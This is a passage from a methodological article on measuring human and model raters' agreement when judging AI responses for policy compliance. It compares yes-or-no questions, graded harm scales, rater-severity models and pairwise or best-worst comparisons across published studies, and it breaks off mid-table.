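Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5%, and the two disagreed on 32.5%, so Claude flagged about 22.5% that o3 did not, and o3 flagged about 10% that Claude did not. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged, plus more because it was stricter, they would have disagreed on only 12.6%. Gemini and o3 flagged similar shares, 36.5% and 35.5%, but still disagreed on 23% of responses.

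Zhang and colleagues give examples of how the models read the rules differently:

- A parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied one. For o3 this was compliant, since the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude considered the omissions a breach of the rule on factual accuracy.
- A user asked for a bank's method of assessing loan risk, and the assistant gave a simplified educational example. Claude passed it. For o3, the response was financial advice and needed a disclaimer.
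- A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen Z slang and emojis, and the assistant declined. Gemini accepted this as polite pushback in the user's interest. Claude considered it a violation, because the Model Spec lets users have their own material transformed.

Claude judged the first and third responses more strictly than the other judges did and the second more leniently, so moving its cut-off could not have made it agree with them on all three. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. However, they had chosen requests in which principles conflicted, so differences in interpretation were probably more common than in ordinary traffic. The judges were also models, and people might differ more in strictness.

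Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 HealthBench labels from 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how lenient physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. This means a typical physician's pass rate was six or seven percentage points from the average.

That 2.4% somewhat understates the role of leniency, because much of the variation in labels comes from some responses being better than others. Leniency accounts for about 4% of the disagreement. A physician may also be strict about one criterion and lenient about another. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this, it appeared to explain roughly another 8% of the variation in labels. Together, the two kinds of leniency would account for about a sixth of the disagreement.

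Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the remaining variation in labels to judgments that vary from case to case. They can't separate consistent opinion from chance because no physician labeled the same case twice. Their figure for this remainder, 81.8% of all variation in labels, overstates disagreement because their model has no separate term for the quality of each response.

A response format that removes differences in cut-off may therefore leave most of the disagreement among compliance raters in place. But physicians share professional training and were judging specific criteria, so crowd raters applying a rule like "be objective" could have much more varied cut-offs.

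### Replacing one broad question with several narrow ones

The main remedy is to ask raters about specific features of a response instead of whether it violates the rule. For the reply about banning cars, the questions might be whether it endorses a position, gives at least one argument for each side, and uses loaded language about either side. Ruth and Owen disagreed over whether the reply was biased enough to be a violation, but they could both answer "yes" to the first question. The policy's writers would then decide which answers amount to a violation, so raters would no longer each need their own cut-off for the rule as a whole.

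Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) introduced MaNeCo, a collection of comments from a Maltese newspaper, in *Annotating for Hate Speech*. They argued that annotators have different thresholds for hate speech, so annotation schemes should avoid using the term as a label. Their layered scheme instead asked whether a comment was negative, whom it targeted and how it expressed the attitude. In a pilot, annotators agreed more under this scheme than when they labeled comments as hate speech or not. But the layered questions may also have been easier. Two people can agree that a comment insults migrants and still disagree about whether it is hate speech, which a moderator may need to know.

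Narrow questions don't guarantee high agreement. HealthBench breaks answer quality into separate criteria, yet its 22.5% disagreement rate gives a kappa of a little under 0.4. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 yes-or-no items, with a kappa of 0.512. JHealthBench-L has a higher kappa despite slightly lower raw agreement because its labels were split about evenly, whereas 77% of HealthBench's were passes.

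A narrow question can still call for a value judgment. Whether a response mentions calling an ambulance is mostly a factual question, but to decide whether it conveys enough urgency, each rater has to set their own cut-off. Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement on criteria with more evaluative language, although the wording explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Rewriting criteria in more factual terms may therefore help less than its advocates hope.

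### The ABC-Eval experiment

The most detailed comparison of narrow yes-or-no questions with other formats comes from research on chatbots. For *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, 100 per chatbot, with about 30 turns each. Other people then evaluated the conversations using four methods.

In their own method, ABC-Eval, annotators marked whether each chatbot turn showed any of 16 behaviors, such as contradicting itself, getting a fact wrong, ignoring the user or insulting someone. In two of the other methods, annotators rated eight broader qualities, such as consistency and relevance, from 1 to 5, either for each turn or for the whole conversation. In the last method, annotators saw two conversations side by side and chose the better one on each of those qualities, or "neither" if they couldn't tell.

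To measure agreement, Finch and colleagues had a second annotator evaluate 100 of the conversations and 50 of the pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was higher for most of the yes-or-no behaviors than for most of the ratings and comparisons. Ratings and comparisons had similar alphas, except that annotators agreed more when comparing the overall quality of two conversations than when rating the quality of one. The estimates for insulting and unintelligible turns were very uncertain because the chatbots rarely produced either.

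Finch and colleagues also tested sensitivity, meaning how well each measure could tell the four chatbots apart. For each measure, they counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The table gives the average count for each method.

| Method | Measures | Average number of chatbot pairs told apart, out of 6 | Median minutes per conversation |
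|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels for each turn | 16 | 3.3 | 25.6 |
| 1-to-5 ratings for each turn | 8 | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| 1-to-5 ratings for the whole conversation | 8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Side-by-side choices | 8 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

Some yes-or-no labels were much more sensitive than the most similar rating. Labels for factual errors distinguished all six pairs, while ratings of informativeness distinguished four when annotators rated each turn and two when they rated whole conversations. But for relevance, the turn ratings were slightly more sensitive than the corresponding labels. On average, the yes-or-no labels and the turn ratings were equally sensitive, which suggests that the advantage over the cheaper methods came largely from examining every turn rather than from the yes-or-no format.

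The third test was how well each measure predicted how students judged the quality of their own conversations. Yes-or-no labels generally predicted this better than ratings of similar qualities, and side-by-side choices were the worst predictors. Labels for emotional understanding, relevance and consistency were among the most useful. This test matters less for policy compliance, because a student can enjoy a conversation in which the chatbot breaks a rule.

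After these tests, Finch and colleagues dropped some of the behaviors. Labeling the remaining set took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, less time than rating individual turns but more than five times as long as rating the whole conversation. They chose the set using the same data that showed its advantages, so those advantages would probably be somewhat smaller in a new sample.

### Whether the format made the difference

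Finch and colleagues conclude that their method is more suitable than ratings or comparisons for measuring separate aspects of a conversation. But they tested the method as a whole, and the yes-or-no format was only one part of it.

The questions differed in more than their answer options. An annotator looking for contradictions has something definite to find, while one rating consistency from 1 to 5 must also decide which inconsistencies count and how much each matters. Finch and colleagues had also revised the behavior definitions over several rounds of piloting, partly to raise agreement, but took the definitions for the ratings and comparisons word for word from an earlier paper.

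The annotators' preparation probably differed too. Before starting a yes-or-no task, annotators labeled three practice conversations and saw explanations of their mistakes. On most tasks, they could continue only if they got fewer than three turns wrong in the last conversation. On the rest, they had to get fewer than two wrong. Finch and colleagues describe this training and screening only for the yes-or-no tasks. All the annotators came from the same pool of 125 experienced workers, but those assigned to yes-or-no tasks had learned what the researchers counted as a violation.

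Finch and colleagues' pilots show how much agreement can change while the format stays the same. In the first pilot, annotators tracked four to nine yes-or-no labels at a time, and alpha was 0.18. In the second, each task had one to four labels, and alpha was 0.49. Part of that increase came from using more graduate-level annotators, but even among them alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. A third pilot introduced training, and alpha was 0.43 for all four annotators and 0.45 for those who had passed the screening. The pilots used only a handful of conversations, and different ones each time, so they can't establish what caused the changes, but they suggest that the number of questions a rater has to keep in mind can matter a good deal.

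Finch and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the response format. To do that, they would have had to train one group of raters on a single narrow question, then randomly assign each rater to a yes-or-no format or a scale. For example, some raters could judge whether a response insults the user, while others rate how insulting it is from 0 to 4. The study's results can still help a policy team choose between complete procedures, particularly if its rules concern things a rater can point to, such as a false statement or a missing disclaimer. They are a weaker guide for a rule about objectivity, which is harder to break into observable behaviors.

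### Turning narrow answers back into a verdict

A team that splits a rule into narrow questions usually still needs an overall verdict or score, and small disagreements on each question can combine into a larger disagreement overall. If two raters agree on each of five questions 95% of the time and their disagreements are independent, they will give identical answers to all five for only 77% of responses. When any "yes" counts as a violation, some of these differences won't affect the verdict, because both raters will have found a violation somewhere. But when most responses comply, a stray "yes" will often change the verdict.

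In *JHealthBench-L*, the physicians' disagreements on individual items carried over into their scores for whole responses. Their scores for the same case differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale where 1 is full marks. Two physicians could therefore agree on three-quarters of the items and still score the same answer noticeably differently.

The effect of a disagreement also depends on how much the question counts toward the score. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), human annotators and a judge model checked responses against each item in a specification separately, and their verdicts had a kappa of 0.86. Changing one verdict about ordinary behavior moved a response's overall score by about 7 percentage points, but changing one about safety moved it by 30 to 100 points, because an unsafe response scored zero and a safe one scored at least 30. Agreement could be poor on the few questions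 that decide the result even when the average kappa across all questions is high, so a team should also measure agreement on those questions and on the final verdict.

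## Graded harm scales

A graded scale records how serious a violation is, which a yes-or-no label can't do. A policy team can then deal with the worst responses first, or notice that a new model breaks the rule as often as the old one but less seriously.

A rater choosing between "violates" and "complies" needs one threshold, while a rater using a scale from 0 to 4 needs four, one for each step up. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) models grading in this way, with each rater having their own set of thresholds. Two raters will give matching grades only if their thresholds are in roughly the same places. A policy that is vague about where a violation begins will usually be even less clear about the line between a 2 and a 3.

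### How grades go wrong

Describing each level in words should help raters apply the same thresholds. Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, used a scale from +1 to −3 on which −2 meant insulting or abusive and −3 meant open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, used a scale from 1, "Not offensive at all", to 6, "Very offensive", which left raters to decide for themselves what a 3 meant.

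Some raters prefer the ends of a scale and others avoid them. Suppose Ruth grades five responses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a colleague who avoids the ends grades them 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. They never rank two responses in opposite orders, but they give the same grade only to the third.

A grade can also mix severity with confidence. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which people said whether posts were offensive by answering no, maybe or yes, and treats the answers as 0, 1 and 2. But someone who answers "maybe" could think the post is mildly offensive, or could have no idea whether its author was joking. Level 0 on Poletto and colleagues' scale has the same problem, because it covers posts that are "neutral, ambiguous or unclear".

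Raters may also mix likelihood into their grades. One might grade instructions for a homemade weapon as a 4 because the weapon could kill someone, while another grades them as a 1 because they probably wouldn't work. A policy team can avoid some of this by asking about severity alone and offering a separate way to express doubt. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) offered an "unsure" option beside grades of 0 to 4.

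Averaging grades can hide a more serious disagreement. Six people rated a tweet joking that Donald Trump would enjoy April Fools' Day, when fake news is acceptable. Three gave it a 0 and three gave it a 2. The average is 1, the same as if all six had answered "maybe". Zhang and Çöltekin propose an "opposition index" to tell such cases apart:

opposition index = 2 × min(share low, share high) × (1 − share middle)

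The index is 1 for the Trump tweet and 0 for six answers of "maybe". A high value gives a policy team reason to check whether raters are reading the rule differently, since small differences in thresholds would more often produce neighboring grades. It doesn't prove that they are, because raters who use only the ends of the scale can produce the same split. Software can't yet reliably identify such posts before people rate them. The models that Zhang and Çöltekin trained to predict disagreement from a post's text often underestimated the index for the most divided posts.

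### Offensiveness grades beside hate-speech labels

Ross and colleagues asked 56 people to judge 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. For each tweet, participants answered yes or no to whether it was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was from 1 to 6. Twenty-five participants, chosen at random, saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

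This design gives six values of Krippendorff's alpha, one for each question in each group. All six were between 0.18 and 0.29, far below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends. The scale didn't raise agreement to that level, but it could still have helped a little. In the severity model, raters whose scores correlate at 0.29 would have an alpha of 0.29 on a fine scale and 0.19 on a yes-or-no label. The format alone could therefore produce a gap about as wide as the observed range, but sampling error could too, because there were only 20 tweets.

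The definition changed people's answers but didn't consistently raise agreement either. Participants who saw it wanted to ban an average of 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. Those who saw it also answered the hate-speech and ban questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases, which suggests that they had largely adopted Twitter's rule as their own view of what to ban. A short definition can therefore move raters' cut-offs without making them agree more. Even six of the researchers, who knew the usual definitions, had an alpha of only 0.38 when pairs of them labeled a larger set of 541 tweets.

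Large groups were much more consistent than individuals. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called it hate speech, and the two groups' shares correlated at 0.895. An alpha of a little over 0.2 is enough to produce a correlation that high when each share averages the answers of 25 or 31 people. A team with dozens of raters per response could therefore rank responses reliably even if any two raters often disagree, but few compliance projects can afford that many raters.

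### Three formats on the same 4,000 tweets

Poletto and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. At least three crowd workers judged each tweet in each of two formats, a yes-or-no label for hate speech and the scale from +1 to −3.

The third was best-worst scaling, in which workers saw four tweets at a time and picked the most and least hateful. Each tweet appeared in four groups. Its score was the share of times workers picked it as most hateful minus the share of times they picked it as least hateful.

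The scale separated tweets that the yes-or-no labels had grouped together. Going by the majority of those labels, about 16% of the tweets were hate speech and the other 84% were not. On the scale, only about 27% were neutral or positive, while half were negative but polite, 20% were abusive, and fewer than 3% openly incited hatred, violence or discrimination.

Poletto and colleagues measure agreement with the crowdsourcing platform's confidence score, which resembles kappa and gives more weight to workers with a good record. They warn that the scores aren't comparable across formats. A rough estimate of how often three people answering at random would get a full score shows why, assuming a full score means that everyone gave the same answer.

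| Format | Share with full confidence | Share expected from three random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | About 70% | About 60% |
| Five-level scale | 25% | About 15% |
| Best-worst choice | About 40% | About 6% |

The yes-or-no label and the scale each beat random answers by about ten percentage points, although the label scores far higher in the first column. Best-worst choices beat random answers by much more. The random figures for the first two formats are approximate because they assume that individual answers had the same distribution as the final results. Counting exact matches gives the scale no credit for near misses, and best-worst choices are easy when the four tweets are very different.

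The question changed along with the format. Workers using the scale judged the content, tone and intention of each tweet, and Poletto and colleagues deliberately kept terms such as "hateful language" out of the level descriptions. Some of the difference between the scale and the label may therefore come from the question.

The scale cost about as much in worker payments as the label but took twice as long to complete. Best-worst scaling took the longest and cost the most.

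Poletto and colleagues also converted all three datasets to yes-or-no labels and trained a simple classifier on each. They scored each classifier by its average F1 over both labels, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The best scores were 0.644 for best-worst scaling, 0.627 for the original labels and 0.594 for the scale. These scores are weak evidence about label quality, because each classifier predicted labels from its own dataset and the share of hate speech differed between datasets.

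### How many levels help

Earlier researchers seem to disagree about whether finer scales are better. Poletto and colleagues cite the objection that a finer scale gives raters more chances to disagree. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of computer-generated text in which people were more consistent on fine or continuous scales than on coarse ones. It also cites decades of psychometric research showing that the number of points on a scale can affect both reliability and raters' behavior.

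Both claims can be true, because they depend on which statistic is used to measure agreement. The table below uses the severity model again, with two raters whose private scores correlate at 0.7. It assumes that the raters have the same thresholds and use every level equally often.

| Levels | Same grade | Ordinary kappa | Quadratically weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
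| 3 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.65 |

With more levels, exact matches become rarer and ordinary kappa falls. Weighted kappa, which gives credit for close grades, rises because the grades record more of each rater's judgment. In the model, going from two levels to five adds 0.15 to weighted kappa, and adding two more levels raises it by only about 0.02. Real raters would probably gain less, since each new level adds a threshold that they may place differently.

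Li and colleagues compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items on all three scales, in random order, and six language models scored the same items. The items came from six tests covering toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries, chatbot answers and sentence similarity. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when some raters score consistently higher than others.

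| Scale | Reliability of the 12-person average | Implied reliability of one person | Agreement between human and model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale, and people also agreed most with one another on that scale. The difference in human agreement between scales looks small in the averages, but there is a clearer drop on the 0–10 scale in the third column, which uses a standard formula to estimate agreement for a single rater from the figure for twelve.

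Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their experiment is weaker evidence about the number of levels than it appears. A rater could enter 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 37 out of 50. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers, and the results don't follow a simple pattern even by range. If wider ranges confused people, 0–100 should have done worst, but it came within 0.013 of 0–5, a gap that could easily be chance with 150 items.

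The best scale also varied by test. On toxicity, the test most like a harm policy, agreement between people and models was 0.86 on the 0–5 scale and 0.83 on each of the others. But 0–100 was best for sentence similarity and 0–10 for chatbot answers. Each test contributed only 25 items, and the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have overtaken. A team choosing a harm scale could reasonably start with 0–5, but it would need a pilot on its own policy to know whether another scale works better.

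The right number of levels may also depend on the question. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), people rated social media comments on ten questions, most with five levels. Alpha was below 0.5 on every question. Sachdeva and colleagues then merged levels, reducing the questions about violence, dehumanization and genocide to two levels and the one about humiliation to three. Agreement rose, especially for violence and dehumanization. They suggest that people may not need five levels to say whether a comment supports genocide. However, they chose which levels to merge after seeing the data, so new raters given two-level questions might not agree as well.

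In the same dataset, people agreed more on whether a comment was hate speech than on any of the component questions. This differs from the ABC-Eval result, where narrow questions produced more agreement than broad ones. The number of answer options may explain part of the difference, since the hate-speech question had three and most of the component questions had five.

### How different groups use a safety scale

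Rastogi and colleagues recruited 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. The raters graded each image from 0 to 4 on how harmful they found it and on how harmful they thought other people would find it.

Women gave an average grade of 1.08 for harm to themselves, and men gave 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. The wording mattered at least as much as gender, since men's average rose from 0.85 to 1.24 when the question was about harm to other people. Raters who see only "How harmful is this?" have to choose whether to grade harm to themselves or to others.

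Rastogi and colleagues also found that some groups used 0 and 4 more often, while others preferred grades from 1 to 3. A difference in average grades between groups could therefore reflect their views of the images or how they use the scale.

Mishra and colleagues used the same data to check whether each group's grades expressed severity as the policy defines it. Five professional raters trained in safety policy had already labeled each image safe, unsafe or unsure. If a group's grades follow the policy, these raters should be more likely to label an image unsafe as the group's grade goes up. With East Asian raters' grades, that likelihood didn't rise consistently between 1 and 3. Subgroups of East Asian and Latinx raters did worst on this test, although they were about as good as other groups at separating images of very different severity. Rank correlation, a common way to check grades,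 largely failed to reveal the problem.

A group that disagrees with the experts' policy will also do badly on the test, so these results don't show that some groups are worse raters. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate differences in how groups use the scale from differences in how they perceive harm. Across the whole pool, grades tracked the experts' labels less closely for bias than for sexual or violent content. The same may be true of grades for a rule about objectivity.

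### Why the expert labels and the public grades can't be compared directly

The images in this dataset have both expert labels and grades from the public, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of response format because the two groups differed in more than their answer options. The experts applied a policy they had trained on, while the public gave personal opinions. Each image also had five expert labels and an average of 32 grades from the public.

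To compare the groups, Rastogi and colleagues had to reduce each group's answers to one per image. They took the experts' most common label. For the public, they kept the higher of each person's two grades and then took the most common result. They then tried each grade in turn as the boundary for "unsafe". About a quarter of the images were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the public. That figure could reflect a gap in the policy, a difference in cut-offs or the method of combining answers.

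The agreement figures are also hard to compare. The public's average reliability was 0.25. The published counts of "unsafe" labels imply a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.29 for the experts, if "unsure" counts as "not unsafe". However, Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favored images on which the experts disagreed. In the full collection of 5,219 images they sampled from, the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.79. The choice of images alone lowered the experts' kappa by about 0.5, more than most of the differences between formats in the experiments above.

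### Correcting for each rater's severity

Some researchers let raters differ and correct for it afterward. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, did this with the dataset that Sachdeva and colleagues describe. Their method comes from educational testing, where some examiners mark more harshly than others. It estimates how hateful each comment is and how strict each rater is at the same time:

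log(probability of grade k / probability of grade k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

- θ is the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. Few comments get a high grade for genocide, so that question has a high δ.
- α is the rater's "severity".
- τ is the difficulty of moving up from grade k − 1 to grade k.

The name "severity" is confusing here because a rater with a high α is reluctant to give high grades, and so would be lenient in a compliance check. Suppose the other three terms cancel out for a certain comment and pair of grades. A rater then chooses the higher grade 50% of the time if α is 0, 27% if α is 1, and 73% if α is −1. The model predicts that these raters will disagree, and it adjusts for each rater's α when estimating θ.

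The estimates depend on overlap between the comments that different raters graded. Each rater graded 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set, and Kennedy and colleagues distributed the other 20 so that chains of shared comments linked the raters. The model could then compare two raters who had no comments in common.

The comment scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, even though alpha was below 0.5 on every question. Both results can hold because alpha measures whether raters are interchangeable on one question, while the final score combines ten questions and several raters after adjusting for rater severity. Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters don't need to give identical answers as long as each one interprets the questions consistently.

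Sachdeva and colleagues checked each rater's consistency with a fit statistic whose expected value is 1. A high value means that a rater's grades are more erratic than the model predicts, and a low value means they are suspiciously regular, perhaps because the rater kept choosing the same options. The team excluded raters with values below 0.37 or above 1.9, along with people who finished too quickly, had extreme severity estimates or failed other checks. This left 8,472 of the 11,143 raters, so some of the high reliability may come from removing almost a quarter of them.

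For compliance work, the main limitation is that each rater gets only one correction, which shifts all of that person's grades in the same direction. This suits someone like Owen, who is more lenient than Ruth. It can't fix the grades of someone who uses only 0 and 4, or reconcile Ruth's grades with those of Hal, who ranks the responses differently. It would also have done little to reduce disagreement among the HealthBench physicians, because overall leniency explained little of it.

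The model also doesn't account for where the policy draws its lines, because it estimates each rater's severity by comparing raters with one another. If most raters are too lenient, the few who apply the policy correctly will look harsh, and the model will adjust their grades toward everyone else's. To catch this, a policy team could include some responses that the policy's authors have already graded and compare the corrected scores with those grades.

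## Pairwise comparisons

A rater who compares two responses doesn't have to decide whether either one breaks the policy. Ruth and Owen, for example, label the car-ban reply differently but make the same choice between it and response B. A team that expects its raters to differ mainly in strictness might therefore hope that comparisons will increase agreement.

### Why strictness cancels out

*Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) describes rating as two steps. The rater forms an impression of how strongly an item shows some quality, such as toxicity, and then turns that impression into an answer. The rater gives a yes-or-no label by checking the impression against a personal threshold, but compares two items by checking one impression against the other, without using the threshold.

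Suppose Ruth's impressions of severity are always one point higher than Owen's. She puts response A at 3 and response B at 1, and he puts them at 2 and 0. The difference is 2 for both of them, so they make the same choice.

This works only if a rater is equally strict about both responses. Suppose Ruth is strict about political slant and relaxed about missing disclaimers, while Owen is the opposite. If one response is slanted and the other lacks a disclaimer, they will pick different ones. Comparisons also don't remove a bias that most raters share. If raters react to the apparent ethnicity of a comment's author despite instructions to ignore it, Narimanzadeh and colleagues expect the bias to affect comparisons as well as labels.

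### Turning choices into scores

Pairwise comparisons measure each response indirectly, through raters' choices between pairs. The usual method is to assume that each response has a score and that raters are more likely to agree on a choice when the two scores are far apart.

Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. In his account, a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, following a normal distribution. If *s* is the severity score of a response, then in suitable units:

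P(A judged worse than B) = Φ(s_A − s_B)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the given value. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which makes the arithmetic easier:

P(A judged worse than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

In this model, the difference between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one as the worse breach. Suppose 75 of 100 raters say response A is a worse breach than response B. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is ln 3, or 1.10, above B's. If 90 of 100 raters say response C is worse than A, the odds are 9 to 1, so C's score is ln 9, or 2.20, above A's. With B set at 0, A scores 1.10 and C scores 3.30.

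These scores also predict the result of a comparison that no rater has made. The odds that a rater judges C worse than B should be 3 × 9, or 27 to 1, so 96% of raters should judge C worse. Thurstone's model predicts 97% from the same data. If only 80% of raters judged C worse, a single severity score per response would describe their judgments poorly. Perhaps they were applying one clause of the rule to some pairs and a different clause to others.

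With many responses, software computes the scores that best fit all the choices at once. Narimanzadeh and colleagues instead use the Elo system from chess, which adjusts the scores of the two compared items after each comparison. An item rated 400 points above its opponent should win about 91% of the time. If each score can change by at most 32 points per comparison, the higher-rated item gains about 3 points by winning and loses about 29 by losing. Raters don't have to judge every pair, which would take 130,816 comparisons for 512 items. In the researchers' simulations, the number of random comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew only a little faster than the number of items.

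On a scale fitted to pairwise comparisons, the distance between two responses depends on how much raters disagree about which one complies better, so a wide gap doesn't necessarily mean a serious breach. If one response complies perfectly and another has a trivial but obvious formatting error, nearly everyone will pick the first, and the two will be far apart on the scale.

### Best-worst choices

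Best-worst scaling yields more comparisons per judgment than showing raters one pair at a time. A rater who picks the best and the worst of four items settles the order of five of the six possible pairs. If Ruth picks B as the best and C as the worst of A, B, C and D, only the order of A and D remains unknown. In Poletto and colleagues' study of Italian tweets, this was the format in which agreement exceeded chance by the widest margin.

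In 2017, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point scale, collecting judgments of how positive or negative 3,207 terms were. The best-worst judgments were more reliable, according to *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022).

Glenn and colleagues were less impressed with the method when they tried it on a task closer to a compliance check. They looked for bias that undercuts the praise in employees' messages about their coworkers, such as "You're a great engineer for a woman!" Four trained linguists first assigned 227 sentences to categories of bias, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.32. They then made best-worst choices among the 107 sentences that at least one of them had flagged. When the researchers split these choices randomly into halves and scored each half separately,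 the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84.

The kappa of 0.32 describes individual labels, while the correlation of 0.84 describes scores that pool many choices, so the two figures don't show that agreement rose. Glenn and colleagues avoided kappa for the best-worst choices because it counts every disagreement as a failure. When raters split over two similar sentences, their disagreement is useful because it gives the sentences similar scores.

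Their objections are mostly practical:

- **Time.** A sentence took 25 seconds to categorize and a group of four took 60 seconds to judge. Because each sentence has to appear in several groups, the 107 sentences took about 3.5 hours per person instead of 45 minutes.
- **Rare violations.** In a larger collection, only 452 of 4,224 sentences showed bias. At that rate, about 64% of random groups of four would contain no biased sentence, and the rater would still have to name the most biased one. The researchers avoided this by screening the sentences first, using the ordinary labels that best-worst scaling was supposed to improve on.
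- **New data.** A score has meaning only relative to the other sentences in the set. When new sentences arrive, the team has to run another round that mixes them with the old ones.

In the same study, the share of linguists who flagged a sentence correlated at 0.72 with its best-worst score. Plain labels from several people therefore already captured much of the ordering when they were kept separate instead of merged into a majority verdict. The study was small, but its sparse data resemble compliance work more closely than most of the research on comparisons does. With a 5% violation rate, 81% of random groups of four outputs would contain no violation.

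### Paintings and translations

Two studies had the same people judge the same items both ways, and in both of them agreement was higher for comparisons.

For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. The specialists rated 50 paintings in their genre from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brushwork and composition. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, with a tie option. The researchers turned each specialist's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the panel's consensus. The correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings.

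Part of that gap reflects the greater effort put into the comparisons, which took about 108 hours of expert time in total, while the ratings took about 7. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one rating per quality, so errors in the comparisons had far more opportunity to average out.

It is fairer to compare single judgments. Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, so that a 4 and a 3 became a win for the first painting and two 3s became a tie. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings, and it was higher for the comparisons in 12 of 15 combinations of genre and quality. This test still puts the ratings at a slight disadvantage, because an expert who slightly prefers one of two paintings may have to give both a 3, which the conversion records as a tie the expert might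 not have chosen. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. But while rating, they could consult reference paintings for each level, which should have helped the ratings.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gains for translation. Professional translators evaluated news translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or only said which of two was better and whether it was much better. The same three people judged each document in all three ways. To make the methods comparable, the researchers reduced every result to "first is better", "second is better" or "tie" before calculating Krippendorff's alpha.

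| Method | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Asking translators to choose the better translation barely raised agreement. Agreement increased by a large amount only when they saw both versions and still marked the errors in each, and only in one language pair. Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side method significantly increased agreement among their experts. They had collected the one-at-a-time data a year earlier for another purpose, and they excluded an outlying annotator's Chinese-to-English segments.

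Seeing two translations together had a clearer effect on consistency. When both Chinese-to-English versions contained the same flawed wording, translators marked the error in both 27% of the time if they saw the versions separately and 68% of the time if they saw them side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. A policy team could also show raters two responses at once and still ask for a separate label on each. Raters would then be less likely to penalize a fault in one response and miss it in the other. However, a mild violation may look acceptable beside a severe one.

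Neither study directly tests the main argument for comparisons, because both converted individual scores into choices before measuring agreement, which removed differences in overall strictness. A translator who scores every translation one point lower than a colleague would, or an expert who does the same with paintings, still produces the same winners. The remaining gains must come from something else, such as finer distinctions or steadier attention. Comparisons might raise agreement more where cut-offs cause most of the disagreement, which was not the case among the HealthBench physicians.

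### When yes-or-no answers agreed more

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The benchmark tests how well language models read people's emotions. Participants chatted with a model about topics such as money or family, then answered questions about each of its replies. In a pilot, three other people read seven of the conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers.

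| Pair of raters | Kappa, yes-or-no questions | Kappa, pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
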